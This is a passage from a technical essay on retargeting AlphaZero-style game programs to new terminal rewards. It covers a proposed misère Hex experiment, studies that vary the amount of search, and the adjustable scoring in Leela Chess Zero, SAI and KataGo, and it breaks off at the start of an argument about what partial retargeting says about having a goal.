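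The method relies on the hypothesis that good actions stay good after a small change. Pettet and colleagues support it with a bound. If the probabilities of what follows each action change by at most η in total, rewards never exceed R in size and the discount factor is γ, then values under best play change by at most γηR/(1 − γ)². With γ = 0.9, R = 1 and η = 0.1, the bound is 9, while values can only range from −10 to +10. They acknowledge that the bound is loose. It gives no limit for an undiscounted game (γ = 1).

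It also assumes that the rewards stay the same. In an inverted board game, every move leads to the same position as before, so η is zero, but the values can change from one end of the scale to the other. The hypothesis fails because some of the best moves become the worst. A designer could set w to zero for an inverted game, which leaves a plain search under the new score. Finding which value of w works better in each game would show whether the old estimates do more good than harm.

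### An experiment to separate old values from old priors

Misère Hex on a small board would suit such an experiment. A 4×4 board has 16 cells, each empty or held by one of two players, so there are at most 3¹⁶, or about 43 million, arrangements. A computer can solve both ordinary and misère Hex exactly at this size and find the positions where the two games require different moves. Researchers can then repeat the experiment on 10×10 and 11×11 boards, which are too large to solve but allow games long enough to show what happens when the end is many moves away.

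The network would first train on ordinary Hex until its outputs were reliable on the positions under test. The experimenter would then give it the misère score and replace each output with a neutral one in turn:

| Priors | Leaf values | What the search uses |
|---|---|---|
| stale | stale | the full old network |
| stale | neutral | old move preferences, no old estimates of who is winning |
| neutral | stale | old estimates of who is winning, no old move preferences |
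| neutral | neutral | only the rules and the new score |

A neutral prior gives every legal move the same probability, and a neutral leaf value is 0. Neutral leaf values add no old preference to the averages, so even a few finished games can be enough to determine which move has the higher average. The search budget would rise from 25 simulations per move to, for example, 100, 400, 1,600, 6,400 and 25,600. Plain search with random playouts would serve as a baseline at every budget. It is a stronger comparison than the last row of the table because each of its simulations reaches the end of a game and returns a new score.

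Testing the policy and value outputs separately is an established technique. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) tests AlphaZero at chess in three ways: with its priors alone, with its value output applied once to each legal move, and with a full search of 400 simulations. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (2023) tests AlphaZero's policy output without search and its value output against exact game results. All these tests used the original goal, but the same methods would work with a new one.

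If the old values are the main obstacle, replacing them should improve play at ordinary search budgets, while replacing the priors should make little difference. If the old priors are the main obstacle, the opposite should happen, especially in positions where the network trained on ordinary Hex gives the correct misère move a tiny prior. Replacing both may improve play by more than the sum of the separate gains, because the old values favor familiar moves and so delay the first visit to neglected ones.

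The network's priors should matter most at the smallest search budgets. In the Go experiments of *When Search Teaches Style*, networks trained without the hand-made prior assigned 0.3% of their prior probability to the required defensive moves, and those moves received 0.3% of the visits. Networks trained with the two forms of the hand-made prior assigned these moves 21.5% and 24.0%, and the moves received 23.1% and 24.3% of the visits even after the hand-made prior was removed. In a search that small, visits largely follow the network's priors, so a new terminal reward can do little to redirect them.

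Equal priors remove the old preferences but also spread the search thinly, so it may reach fewer finished games. An extra test could shuffle the old probabilities at random among the legal moves, which would keep the priors as concentrated as before but remove their information about the old goal. Neutral leaf values reduce the differences between moves' average values, which gives the exploration term more weight. The experimenter should therefore repeat the test with several values of the exploration constant, and use the same default value for untried moves throughout.

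The choice of opponent also affects what the results can show. The stale network with the new score could play misère Hex against an identical network that still uses the old score. The second program will try to complete its own chain, so the first should win easily if the new score has any effect on it. That match would answer the question that the 0.00% leaves open, but an easy win wouldn't show how well the retargeting works. Matches against plain search and the misère specialist would measure that better, and on the 4×4 board the solver can check each move.

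On the solved board, the most useful positions are those in which the player can win under either rule, but every correct ordinary move is wrong under the misère rule. Whether a program chooses a correct ordinary move or a correct misère move there shows which goal it is following. Recording the terminal share for every move would also test the mixture formula, which predicts the point at which the averages switch.

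AlphaZero plays almost the same game every time from the same position, so Tomašev and colleagues chose the first 20 half-moves of each game at random, in proportion to their visit counts. On a 4×4 board, 20 half-moves would be the whole game, so it would be better to start from many different positions and have the players swap sides. About 800 games give an 80% chance of distinguishing a true score of 55% from an even 50%. Testing four combinations at six budgets would therefore require 19,200 games against each opponent, not counting repeats with newly trained networks.

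## Studies that vary the amount of search

If less search means less retargeting, a program whose network was trained on the old goal should follow the new goal more closely as it searches more. Most studies vary the amount of search but keep the goal fixed, so they test this only indirectly. They show what search adds when the network's value estimates suit the goal, or when the environment has changed. The closest thing to a direct test was an experiment on people.

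"More search" can mean more simulations, greater depth or more finished games reached. These often but not always increase together. In a chess position with thirty legal moves, 800 simulations spread evenly do not cover every move and reply. If the search follows only two moves in each position, the same 800 simulations reach the ninth half-move. If the game cannot end for another twenty half-moves, neither search reaches a finished game, so a new terminal reward does not affect either one.

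*Learning Multi-Timescale Abstractions for Hierarchical Combinatorial Planning* (2026) similarly splits the error of a fixed-depth search into error from a wrong model of the environment, error from wrong leaf values, and chance variation in the search. AlphaZero uses the exact rules, so its model error is zero. More simulations should reduce the chance variation, but they reduce a stale network's leaf error only if they reach finished games.

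### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

Silver and colleagues ran a tournament in which every program had five seconds per move. AlphaGo Zero was rated 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it. This gap of 2,130 points is larger than the 1,714 points between AlphaGo Fan and AlphaGo Master, the version that beat top professionals 60–0 in early 2017.

The 2,130 points that search adds do not measure how much of the program's play a new reward could redirect, because for most of a game of Go, the search gains its strength by comparing the network's estimates several moves ahead. If the network was trained on the old reward, more search might therefore strengthen play toward the old goal in the opening and toward the new one near the end of the same game.

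The tournament also compared only two settings, so it gives no curve between no search and five seconds of it.

### Jones's exchange rate between training and search

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured that curve for ordinary Hex. Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, varying their width, depth and training time, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Each pair of snapshots played 1,024 games, swapping colours for half of them. Jones used MoHex, a program that plays Hex perfectly on boards up to 9×9, to set the rating of perfect play at zero.

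Training and the main matches used a search tree of 64 nodes. Jones then varied the tree from 1 to 512 nodes for a selection of 9×9 snapshots. As the tree grew, each snapshot's rating rose slowly, then quickly, then levelled off. Across the snapshots, ten times as much training compute reduced the search compute needed for the same playing strength by a factor of about fifteen.

This trade-off between training and search holds only when both serve the same goal. With an inverted score, extra training on ordinary Hex would no longer reduce the search needed and might even increase it. A better-trained network usually has sharper priors and larger gaps between its leaf values, and both delay the effect of a new score.

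Jones varied only the number of simulations directly. On a 9×9 board a winning chain needs at least nine stones, so no game can end before move 17, and even a 512-node search from the empty board will probably reach few finished games. On a 3×3 board a game can end at move 5. Repeating the test with the misère score on each board size would show whether the number of simulations matters by itself or mainly because a larger search reaches more finished games. This would take little effort or compute, since Jones published the code, models and data, and all the original matches took about 100 hours on graphics processors.

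### What planning adds in unfamiliar settings

Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020), in *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, studied how much MuZero gains from search during training and how much at test time. They used eight tasks: three Pac-Man-like or Atari games, three tasks controlling simulated bodies, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and 9×9 Go. They scaled the scores so that a randomly initialised network gets 0% and full MuZero gets 100%.

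| Where the program uses search | Median score |
|---|---|
| One-step lookahead for training targets, no tree search | 46.7% |
| Full search for training targets only | 68.5% |
| Full search for choosing moves in training only | 66.7% |
| Both uses in training, none at test time | 90.3% |
| Both uses in training, and at test time | 100% |

Most of the benefit thus comes from search during training, which shapes the network. A terminal reward changed after training can act only through test-time search, which adds the last ten points. Results varied widely around the median, and only 9×9 Go and Acrobot, a task of swinging up a two-part pendulum, benefited strongly from search at test time.

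Hamrick and colleagues then ran the trained programs with up to 625 simulations per move in every task except Go. The normal number, 10 to 50 depending on the task, gave a score 7.4 percentage points higher than no search. At 625 simulations, the median score was 4.7 points lower than at the normal number. They suggest that errors in MuZero's learned model may build up over long imagined sequences.

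They also replaced the learned model with the real simulator, which makes the program more like AlphaZero. The moves and rewards are exact, and only the priors and leaf values come from the network. Searching beyond the normal budget now helped, but by a median of only about 2 points. The score in Ms. Pacman more than doubled, though the search also had access to information the player could not normally see, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible.

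Hamrick and colleagues ran the test most relevant to a stale network in Minipacman, a small version of Ms. Pacman with many possible mazes. They trained programs on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and tested them on new ones. When search used the learned model, it helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, and then scores fell sharply. With the real simulator, the gains were larger, especially for programs trained on few mazes. But scores levelled off far below what training directly on the test mazes would give, and had started to fall by 3,125 simulations.

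In Minipacman, even an exact model and thousands of simulations did not make up for a network that had trained in different mazes from those it was tested in. A full recovery under a new terminal reward therefore seems less likely at similar search budgets. The comparison is loose because the goal in Minipacman never changed. Its rewards also arrive throughout the game, which should make correction easier than in chess, where the only reward comes at the end.

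Ignoring the priors may be a poor remedy when they are bad. When Hamrick and colleagues replaced the tree search with a breadth-first search, which tries every action regardless of its prior, performance collapsed, even with the real simulator. In Sokoban, where five simulations are enough to try each action once, picking the action with the highest resulting value was much worse than following the priors without any search. They attribute this to the value output being least accurate after actions the program rarely takes. A search that picks the highest of many poor estimates will often pick the largest overestimate.

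Flattening the priors of a stale network carries the same risk. It brings neglected moves into the search sooner, but the network's value estimates for the positions after those moves may be wrong even for the old goal. In a board game, flattening is safest where the search can follow a neglected move to the end of the game.

Hamrick and colleagues also varied search depth separately, but only during training. They fixed the number of simulations, limited the tree to 1, 2, 3 or 5 steps or left it unlimited, and then tested the priors without search. Two steps were enough for reasonable performance even in Sokoban and Go. A shallow search can therefore train a capable player for a fixed goal, but it may not be enough to redirect that player later, when the new score has to enter the tree during the search for a single move.

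### The same number of simulations, with and without the goal in view

The maze experiments by Tamassia and Böhmer separate the number of simulations from the other two quantities. Their agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and nothing otherwise, so the reward came only at the end, as in a board game. In one test, they placed the agent near a wall whose gap had moved and built a tree of 512 nodes, eight times the budget used in training. Without a ban on returning to earlier squares, the search kept planning toward the old gap and never explored beyond the wall. With the ban, a tree of the same size reached the goal several times and concentrated on routes toward it.

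Without the ban on repeated positions, the tree could still grow deep, but much of that depth came from moves into the wall. The maze had a discount factor of 0.95, so each wasted step reduced the old value by 5%, and halving it took about fourteen steps. A chess search has no discount, so this slow correction would not happen. In Hex, the ban would have no effect, because stones never leave the board and no position can recur.

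A search can also reach finished games through playouts. In *Brick Tic-Tac-Toe*, Tan and Motani (2022) used a 7×7 board on which four in a row wins and neither player can use one square, the brick. They trained AlphaZero with the brick in the centre and tested it with the brick one square away diagonally. The first player can always win with correct play, wherever the brick starts. The tournament included the same AlphaZero network with no search, 100 simulations and 1,000 simulations; a plain tree search with 1,000 or 10,000 random playouts; and a minimax program that looked two half-moves ahead.

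All the methods could win as first player with the brick in its training position, but AlphaZero was the only one that failed to win once the brick moved. Tan and Motani report that more simulations were not enough to fix this for some new brick positions, but that training with at least two different positions helped. A search can cope with such a change either by reaching real outcomes or by using leaf values that are still right. Random playouts reach real outcomes because each one continues to the end of the game. The minimax program searched only two half-moves ahead, but the hand-written formula it used to score positions presumably remained valid when the brick moved.

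Pettet and colleagues describe a trade-off between old values, which are steady but biased, and averages from a fresh search with playouts, which are unbiased but noisy. They also tried putting the old values inside the tree, closer to AlphaZero's design, and report that combining the old values with the search averages outside the tree worked at least as well.

Recent work has mostly studied other problems. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning Through Monte-Carlo Planning* (Dam, Panaganti and colleagues, 2026) addresses simulators that differ from the real world. Changing the terminal reward leaves the simulator accurate but makes the leaf values wrong. *Latent Poincaré Shaping for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) varies the amount of test-time search on mathematics problems, but its value output was trained for the same task. Accuracy on a set of 2024 competition problems rose from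 about 30% with 1 simulation to about 56% with 128, with most of the gain in the first 4 to 16 simulations.

That program reaches finished solutions, but it chooses among them by the network's predicted value. As with MuZero, there is no rule-based score that a programmer could change to get a different kind of answer.

### People under time pressure

Keramati, Smittenaar and colleagues (2016), in *Adaptive integration of habits into depth-limited planning defines a habitual-goal–directed spectrum*, tested whether people plan a few steps ahead and then rely on values stored from experience. They call this strategy "plan-until-habit". If a person plans k steps ahead, the value of taking action a in state s is

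Q(s,a) = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(k−1) · r₍k−1₎ + γ^k · Q_habit(s′,a′)

The r terms are the rewards the person expects at each planned step, and γ is the discount factor. Q_habit is the stored value of the best action a′ in the state s′ where planning stops. It has the same role as the leaf value in AlphaZero. The main difference is that AlphaZero averages results from many depths, while this formula uses a stored value at only one. With k = 0, the person acts purely from habit.

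In each trial, a participant chose between two images. Each image usually led to one of two middle states (probability 0.7) and occasionally to the other (0.3). The participant then chose between two more images, which led in the same way to one of four end states. Only one end state held a point, which stayed there for about five trials on average and then jumped to one of the other three. Each jump changed the value of two end states but left the available choices and their probabilities the same, so it worked much like a new terminal reward.

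Suppose a participant's first choice leads to its usual middle state, A, and a rare second transition then leads to the point. That end state is easier to reach from the other middle state, B, so someone who plans both steps will switch to the other image next time. Someone who plans one step relies on the stored values of A and B, and A's value has just risen. If the values are now 0.8 for A and 0.1 for B, the first image is worth 0.7 · 0.8 + 0.3 · 0.1 = 0.59 and the other is worth 0.31 (with no discount), so this person repeats the first choice.

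The three depths predict different choices after a trial that earned the point:

| First and second transition | Both steps planned (k = 2) | One step planned (k = 1) | Habit only (k = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| common, common | repeat | repeat | repeat |
| common, rare | switch | repeat | repeat |
| rare, common | switch | switch | repeat |
| rare, rare | repeat | switch | repeat |

Keramati and colleagues randomly divided thirty students into two groups of fifteen, giving one group 2 seconds for each response and the other 0.7 seconds. The pattern for full planning appeared in both groups but was stronger in the group with more time, both after trials that earned the point (P = 0.011) and after trials that did not (P = 0.027). The pattern for one-step planning was stronger in the group with less time after trials that earned the point (P = 0.034), but the groups did not differ after trials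 that did not earn it (P = 0.9).

They then fitted every combination of full planning, one-step planning and pure habit to the choices, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. In both groups, the best model of the first choice mixed full planning with one-step planning and left out pure habit. One-step planning had a larger weight under time pressure (P < 0.01). At the second choice, where only one step remains, the weight of habit averaged 0.37 in the group with more time and 0.59 in the group under time pressure. Participants who relied more on stored values at one stage also tended to do so at the other.

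The results also suggest that people use stored values when they stop planning early. Someone who planned one step and treated everything beyond it as worth zero would see no difference between the first two images, since neither gives a point immediately, but the participants were not indifferent. Similarly, a game program with neutral leaf values could not distinguish between moves in any search that reached no finished game.

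When the reward moved and people had less time, their choices depended more on values learned before the move. This result is the best available support for the claim that less search means less retargeting. The evidence is modest because the groups were small, one of the four comparisons between them showed no difference, and the researchers controlled time rather than search depth, which they inferred from the choices.

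Other features of the experiment also limit the comparison with a stale network. People's stored values kept changing, whereas a stale network's values stay fixed. The simulations used a learning rate of 0.55 for habits, taken from fits to the time-pressured group, and at that rate three visits correct about 91% of an error. The time-pressured group also completed 500 trials, compared with 350 for the other group, and the extra practice could have strengthened its habits. *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, a study with a 0.6-second limit, makes this plausible. In that study, models in which a habit's strength varied with repetition fitted the data better than models with a constant strength. At least half the participants also seemed to adjust the habit's influence depending on whether it agreed with the current goal, which AlphaZero's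 averages do not do.

Habits may also be fixed sequences of actions rather than stored values. In *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, Dezfouli and Balleine (2013) tested an account of this kind, in which a goal-directed process chooses between whole sequences and single actions. If that account is right, habits resemble leaf values less closely, because someone short of time might carry out a familiar sequence without estimating the value of the state where planning stopped.

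Finally, two-step plans in this task reach an end state and one-step plans do not, so the results cannot show whether depth helps apart from reaching the reward. A version with a fourth stage could separate the two effects, because neither kind of plan would reach the reward. If only reaching the reward matters, people who plan two steps should then adapt as slowly as people who plan one when the reward moves.

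## Go and chess engines with adjustable scoring

Leela Chess Zero (Lc0) and the Go program KataGo let users change the value of a result without training a new network. Their networks predict several results separately, so the search can apply new scores to unfinished positions as well as finished games. This removes much of the old goal's influence on the search averages when the change is small, such as a new value for draws, but much less when the game is inverted.

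### Re-pricing unfinished positions

Instead of one expected result, an outcome head gives the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. If the new terminal reward assigns a score r to each result, the search can use this leaf value:

v′ = p(win) · r(win) + p(draw) · r(draw) + p(loss) · r(loss)

Suppose White must win, so that a draw counts as a loss, and the network gives these probabilities for two of White's moves:

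| Move | Win | Draw | Loss | Value under normal scoring | Value if a draw counts as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | +0.20 | −0.40 |
| B | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 | +0.05 | −0.30 |

Under normal scoring, A is better because it rarely loses. When a draw is as bad as a loss, only the chance of winning matters, so B is better. If a draw is worth d, A is worth 0.20 + 0.60d and B is worth 0.05 + 0.35d, so B becomes better when d falls below −0.6.

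A network with a single value output would give A +0.20 and B +0.05 under both rules. If the finished games in the tree end in the proportions shown in the table, then by the mixture formula B's average would overtake A's only once more than 60% of simulations ended in finished games. With the outcome head, B is ahead even if no simulation reaches the end of a game.

All of Lc0's networks have had an outcome head since July 2019, according to Lc0's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020). Older networks counted a draw as half a win, as AlphaZero did. In the post's sample engine output, White has a 39.5% chance of winning, 32.4% of drawing and 28.1% of losing in a line starting with the queen's pawn. The position is worth +0.11 to White under normal scoring and −0.21 if a draw counts as a loss for White.

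The post also describes two drawn games from the Top Chess Engine Championship. In one, Stockfish's evaluation was 0.0 from move 22 onward, but Lc0's estimated chance of a draw stayed below 50% until move 50. In the other, Lc0 predicted a draw from early on. A player who needed a win would still have had real chances in the first game and almost none in the second.

### What the probabilities leave out

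The outcome head learned its probabilities from games that both sides played under the old scoring. Applying new scores to those probabilities therefore gives the value of the old style of play under the new scoring. In the example, White wins 30% of games after move A when a draw is an acceptable result. If White took more risks and won 45% of those games, A would be worth −0.10, better than B. But Black now needs only a draw and could steer for quieter positions. If that cut White's wins to 20%, A would be worth −0.60.

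The search can find some of the play that suits the new goal, because it chooses moves for both sides using values recalculated for that goal. But the estimates at the leaves are still based on how players with the old goal would continue the game.

This limitation is most serious for an inverted game. With −1 for a win and +1 for a loss, the formula gives p(loss) − p(win), which is the old value with its sign flipped. Hex has no draws, so the two probabilities contain no more information than the single value. The networks that lost every game of misère Hex would therefore have gained only a sign flip from an outcome head.

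A new winning condition can depend on an outcome that the network doesn't predict. For example, the win, draw and loss probabilities for ordinary chess don't include the probability that a king reaches the centre first.

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2017) developed a general version of rescoring in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*. They describe each step by a list of features φ and write the reward as φ · w, where the weights w define the goal. For each state and action, the system learns ψ, the expected discounted sum of future features under its current policy. The policy's value for any new goal is then ψ · w, with no further training. In a board game, φ can mark whether the game has just ended in a win, draw or loss. The entries of ψ are then the outcome head's three probabilities, and w contains the three scores.

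They also prove that if ψ is exact, choosing the action with the highest recalculated value in every state does at least as well under the new reward as each old policy. In a board game, this would hold only against a fixed opponent, as with Bertsekas's rollout. The guarantee is also weak if the old policies are terrible at the new goal. In misère Hex, a player could do at least as well as one who tries to connect and still lose nearly every game.

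### A reward that changes during training

In *Self-Play Learning Without a Reward Metric* (2020), Schmidt, Moran and colleagues used an outcome head because their reward changed throughout training. They wanted a program that won quickly, but they didn't want to decide how much each saved move was worth. So they set the reward for a finished game to the fraction of recent self-play games that had gone worse for the same side. As play improved, the reward for the same result changed, so a network that predicted rewards directly would have kept going out of date.

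Their network predicts the chances of a win, draw and loss, and also how many more moves a win or a loss would take. For example, the chances might be 0.60 for a win, 0.05 for a draw and 0.35 for a loss, with 11 moves left if the player wins and 14 if the player loses. If F is the current reward function, the position's value is

0.60 · F(win in 11) + 0.05 · F(draw) + 0.35 · F(loss in 14)

The method was tested on a game with two chess kings on a 3×9 board, where a player wins by reaching the far edge or capturing the other king. After each round of training, the program played 18 games against a perfect player. Programs trained on plain wins, draws and losses had trouble learning to win quickly, and even at the end of training they did not hold out as long as possible in lost positions. A hand-tuned reward for speed led quickly to the best play. The program with the changing reward learned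 more slowly at first, because it had no earlier results to compare, but then learned fast.

Schmidt and colleagues conclude that a network that predicts outcomes "is not made obsolete when the reward function is switched out". Their experiment supports this only for mild changes with continued training. The changes kept the same ranking of results, from fast wins at the top to fast losses at the bottom. The network also kept training after each change, so new games could correct both its priors and its predictions.

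The network predicts only an average game length, which also limits the rewards it can handle. Suppose half of a player's wins take 10 moves and half take 26, so the network predicts 18. If a new rule counted wins after move 20 as draws, recalculating values from this prediction would count all these wins in full, although half would now be draws. To handle such a rule correctly, the network would need to predict the whole distribution of game lengths.

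### Draw score and contempt in Leela Chess Zero

Version 0.24 of Lc0, released in March 2020, added a setting for the value of a draw. Users can make the engine seek or avoid draws, or play Armageddon, a tie-break format in which a draw counts as a win for Black. The developers also did a test training run on only Armageddon games.

A release post three years later (Lc0, 2023) reports that the draw score worked less well than hoped. It had little effect on the engine's choice of openings, and Armageddon results suffered because White has only a slim chance of beating a strong modern engine from the starting position.

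Those slim chances may also explain the small effect on openings. Suppose one opening gives White a 6% chance of winning and has an old prior of 40%, while another gives a 5% chance and has an old prior of 60%. If a draw counts as a loss, the two are worth 0.06 and 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. With 30 legal moves and c = 1.25, the formula from Grill and colleagues still gives the worse opening about 54% of the visits after 800 simulations. The better one would overtake it only after about 2,400. The new scoring ranks the openings correctly, but the gap is so small that the old priors decide the move when there are few simulations.

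Version 0.30 simplified the draw score to a single number from White's perspective, with 0 for ordinary chess and −1 for Armageddon. It also added contempt, the chess programmers' term for playing as if the opponent were weaker. The user enters the assumed strength of the players and the rating difference between them, and Lc0 adjusts the network's win, draw and loss probabilities to match, leaving the draw score unchanged. Finished games are still scored by the rules, so contempt should matter less as the search reaches more of them.

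For a game that White must win, the post recommends a draw score of −1 and contempt equal to White's rating advantage. For Armageddon games, it suggests adding 30 to 100 rating points to that advantage to account for White's extra thinking time. The contempt setting partly fixes the problem of old probabilities because it replaces the assumption that the players are equally strong. However, it doesn't model a White player who takes risks because a draw counts as a loss.

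The post also warns that these adjustments leave the policy unchanged, and it advises searching at least 10,000 nodes (positions) to get the intended result. This fits the claim that a new goal has a weaker effect with less search. With the constants used earlier and a deduction of 0.2 for untried moves, 10,000 simulations are enough to try any move with a prior above roughly 0.12%, compared with about 0.55% for 800 simulations. The advice comes from the engine's developers, but the post includes no match results or measurements to show how they chose the number.

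They also tried contempt in odds games, where Lc0 starts without some of its pieces. It played reasonably well when missing up to a rook and a knight, but poorly when missing bishops that would otherwise have been blocked in. Lc0's *GM Matthew Sadler on WDL contempt* (2024) later announced a fix for a bug that had weakened contempt in networks with a naturally high draw rate. Tests of contempt in earlier versions may therefore understate its effect in those networks.

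### Why Go programs give away points

Morandin, Amato and colleagues write in *SAI* that Go programs trained only on wins and losses choose poor moves when they are ahead, often win by a small margin and play badly in handicap games. These programs also train with a fixed komi, the bonus that White gets for moving second, so they cannot adapt to a different one.

SAI, their modification of the open-source program Leela Zero, replaces the single value output with two numbers, α and β. They define a curve for the player's chance of winning with x bonus points:

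p(win) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(α + x)))

Here α is the player's expected lead on the board and β is the steepness of the curve, which is high when the final score is nearly certain. Setting x to the actual komi for White, or to minus the komi for Black, gives the ordinary chance of winning. A lower x gives the chance of winning by a larger margin.

Suppose that, after komi, move A leaves a player 12 points ahead and move B leaves the player 9 points ahead, with β = 1 for both. The player's chances of winning are 99.999% and 99.988%, which give the search almost no basis for preferring A. If the program uses the same network outputs but subtracts a hypothetical 10-point penalty, the player leads by 2 points after A, with an 88% chance of winning, and trails by 1 point after B, with a 27% chance.

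SAI averages the chance of winning over a range of imaginary penalties or bonuses. Two settings, λ and μ, determine the ends of the range. A setting of 0 places an end at the actual komi, and a setting of 1 places it at the adjustment that would make the current position even. The program plays only to win when both settings are 0, but when both are 1 it treats every position on its turn as even and plays for as many points as it can get.

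The program sets the range once per search, at the current position. If it recalculated the range at every leaf, a line containing a blunder would get a bonus that partly hid how bad the blunder was.

SAI's training prepared it for these changes by including many combinations of position and komi. In the 9×9 version, about a third of self-play games began from the middle of an earlier game, with a new komi that made the position even. In earlier work on 7×7 boards, the network could not learn accurate values for α and β without these extra games. But the 9×9 network does not receive the komi as an input, so new settings for λ and μ leave its priors unchanged.

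### How much SAI gains and loses

The second SAI paper, by Morandin, Amato and colleagues, measures the effect of these settings on a 9×9 board. Three strong networks played 400 games at each setting. In the results below, the program used the new settings only when its estimated chance of winning was above 50%. The figures are averages for the three networks playing White, and the margins count only the games they won.

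| λ, μ | Wins against itself | Average winning margin | Wins against a weaker network | Average winning margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 69.2% | 8.9 | 97.2% | 7.5 |
| 0.5, 0 | 64.2% | 17.5 | 97.7% | 17.7 |
| 1, 0 | 60.8% | 18.7 | 95.5% | 24.2 |
| 1, 0.5 | 52.5% | 22.4 | 90.7% | 36.2 |

The same networks, with the same priors, won by two to five times as many points when the search rewarded the margin of victory. Against the weaker network, the mildest setting more than doubled the margin without lowering the win rate. Against an equal opponent, larger margins came with a win rate 5 to 17 percentage points lower. The table's margins exclude lost games, so they may make risky play look better than it is.

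The win rate fell less when the program waited longer before changing its goal. When the mildest setting applied only above a 70% chance of winning, the win rate against an equal opponent was 66.2% and the average margin was still 16.5 points. The 3-percentage-point fall in the win rate was not statistically significant. This makes sense, since a program that is far ahead can usually try for more points and still win.

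These results show that retargeting can work without new training, but the new goal was related to the old one. A player who leads by 12 points is also winning, so the two goals usually favour similar positions. The network had also learned how the chance of winning depends on the margin. A network trained with only one komi would be harder to retarget this way.

Morandin and colleagues also compared SAI with a strong 9×9 network for the standard Leela Zero. Each program played 200 games as White against the same weaker network, with SAI set to λ = 1 and μ = 0. Two strong amateur players then judged 20 winning games from each program without knowing which program had played them.

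| | Leela Zero | SAI |
|---|---|---|
| Wins out of 200 | 200 | 194 |
| Average margin in the judged games | 6.3 points | 16.0 points |
| Judged games with no poor moves by the winner | 55% | 90% |
| Wins in 400 games against each other | 359 | 41 |

Leela Zero was clearly the stronger player but gave away far more points, so its greater skill at winning evidently did not make it good at winning by a lot. The judges' sample is small and the two programs had different networks, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of changing the scoring than SAI's results with λ and μ are.

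An inaccurate estimate of the position can occasionally help an engine win. Three strong SAI networks gave a weaker one two extra stones at the start and received a komi of 8.5. With normal estimates, two of them won less than 5% of these games. With λ = 0.5, which makes a losing position look better than it is, they won 12.0% and 22.5%. The third network did not improve, and λ = 1 gave no further gain. Morandin and colleagues had expected the optimistic estimate to keep the stronger network playing solidly until its weaker opponent made a mistake. The benefit therefore depends on the opponent, as it does with contempt in chess.

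### KataGo's score bonus and rule inputs

KataGo predicts the whole distribution of final scores. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes separate outputs for the chance of winning, the score difference and the eventual owner of each point on the board. The search adds a bonus for the score to the usual +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. If x is the final score difference, the bonus is

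0.5 · (2/π) · arctan((x − x₀) / b)

where b is the width of the board and x₀ is the score the network expects at the start of the search. The curve is steepest near x₀, so an extra point still counts when the program is far ahead. SAI achieves the same thing with its imaginary penalties.

On a 19×19 board, one certain extra point near x₀ is worth the same as a 0.8 percentage point increase in winning chance, and ten extra points are worth 7.7 percentage points. The bonus always lies between −0.5 and +0.5, so every win scores higher than any loss.

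KataGo used this bonus throughout its training. Changing the bonus's weight changes the leaf values immediately, but the priors still reflect searches that used the old weight. Wu found that predicting scores and ownership made training noticeably more efficient. This supports including the extra outputs, but it doesn't show how well a trained network adapts to a new weight.

To handle changes in the rules, KataGo instead gives its network the komi, the rule on repeated positions and the rule on suicide moves as inputs. Training varied all of these at random. The komi usually followed a normal distribution with mean 7 and standard deviation 1, but in 5% of games the standard deviation was 10. Changing the komi from 7.5 to 6.5 can change the winner of a finished game, but the network has trained on games with both values. Only about one game in 200 would have had a komi above 20, so the network's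 estimates should be less reliable for such games.

### Training on the score instead of the result

The obvious alternative to SAI's curve is to train a network to maximise the score difference. In a game without chance, a perfect player who maximises the score also wins every winnable game, so it might seem that a program trained on the score should be at least as good at winning.

Researchers trained a version of Leela Zero on the score difference in 9×9 Go, using the same process as for SAI, which learned from wins and losses. Training converged early, and the score-trained program ended about 1,500 Elo points below SAI, which means it would win fewer than one game in 5,000 against SAI. A strong amateur who studied its games noted that it could not sacrifice points to improve its chances of winning.

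This happens because uncertainty affects the two goals differently. Suppose one move wins by half a point 90% of the time and otherwise loses by half a point, for an average margin of +0.4. Another wins by 20 points 30% of the time and otherwise loses by 5, for an average of +2.5. A program that maximises the average score chooses the second move, even though that move loses 70% of the time. A player trying to win as often as possible should reduce uncertainty when ahead and increase it when behind, but a player maximising the average score has no reason to do either.

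Go has no random element, but a program that cannot search to the end of the game is still uncertain about the result. The two goals therefore conflict only when play is imperfect. By contrast, perfect players of Hex and misère Hex would still need different moves. This also helps explain why SAI's modest settings work well, since they still measure a chance of winning, only with a larger required margin.

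### Stalemate as a win in retrained chess

Tomašev and colleagues retrained AlphaZero for a chess variant in which stalemate counts as a win, so the variant is a useful comparison for changes made only during search.

The share of decisive games under this rule was roughly the same as in ordinary chess, although many endings that are normally drawn become wins. With White's king on d6 and pawn on e7 against a Black king on e8, for example, White can win by moving the king to e6, which gives stalemate. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the study, had expected more decisive games. He found that openings and middlegames were also very similar to those in ordinary chess, and that the main differences were in endgames.

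With an ordinary chess network, a new terminal reward could therefore correct much of the play that has to change, at least in endings where stalemate is only a few moves away. The network's outcome head would not be enough to calculate values under the new rule, though, because it predicts only the total chance of a draw, which includes repetition, insufficient material and stalemate. If the chance of a draw is 60%, the value under the new rule depends on how much of that comes from stalemate and which side forces it. A network would need separate outputs for stalemate by each side. Even then, it would have learned how often stalemate occurs from games in which the stronger side was trying to avoid it and the weaker side was trying to reach it.

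## What partial retargeting shows about having a goal

With a new terminal reward and an old network, an AlphaZero-style program plays for the new goal near the end of a game and much as before everywhere else. It is tempting to read this as a fact about the program's goals:

1. A system that represents a goal changes its behaviour when the goal changes, without relearning.
2. An AlphaZero-style program changes its behaviour only partly.
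3. So the program has the goal only partly.

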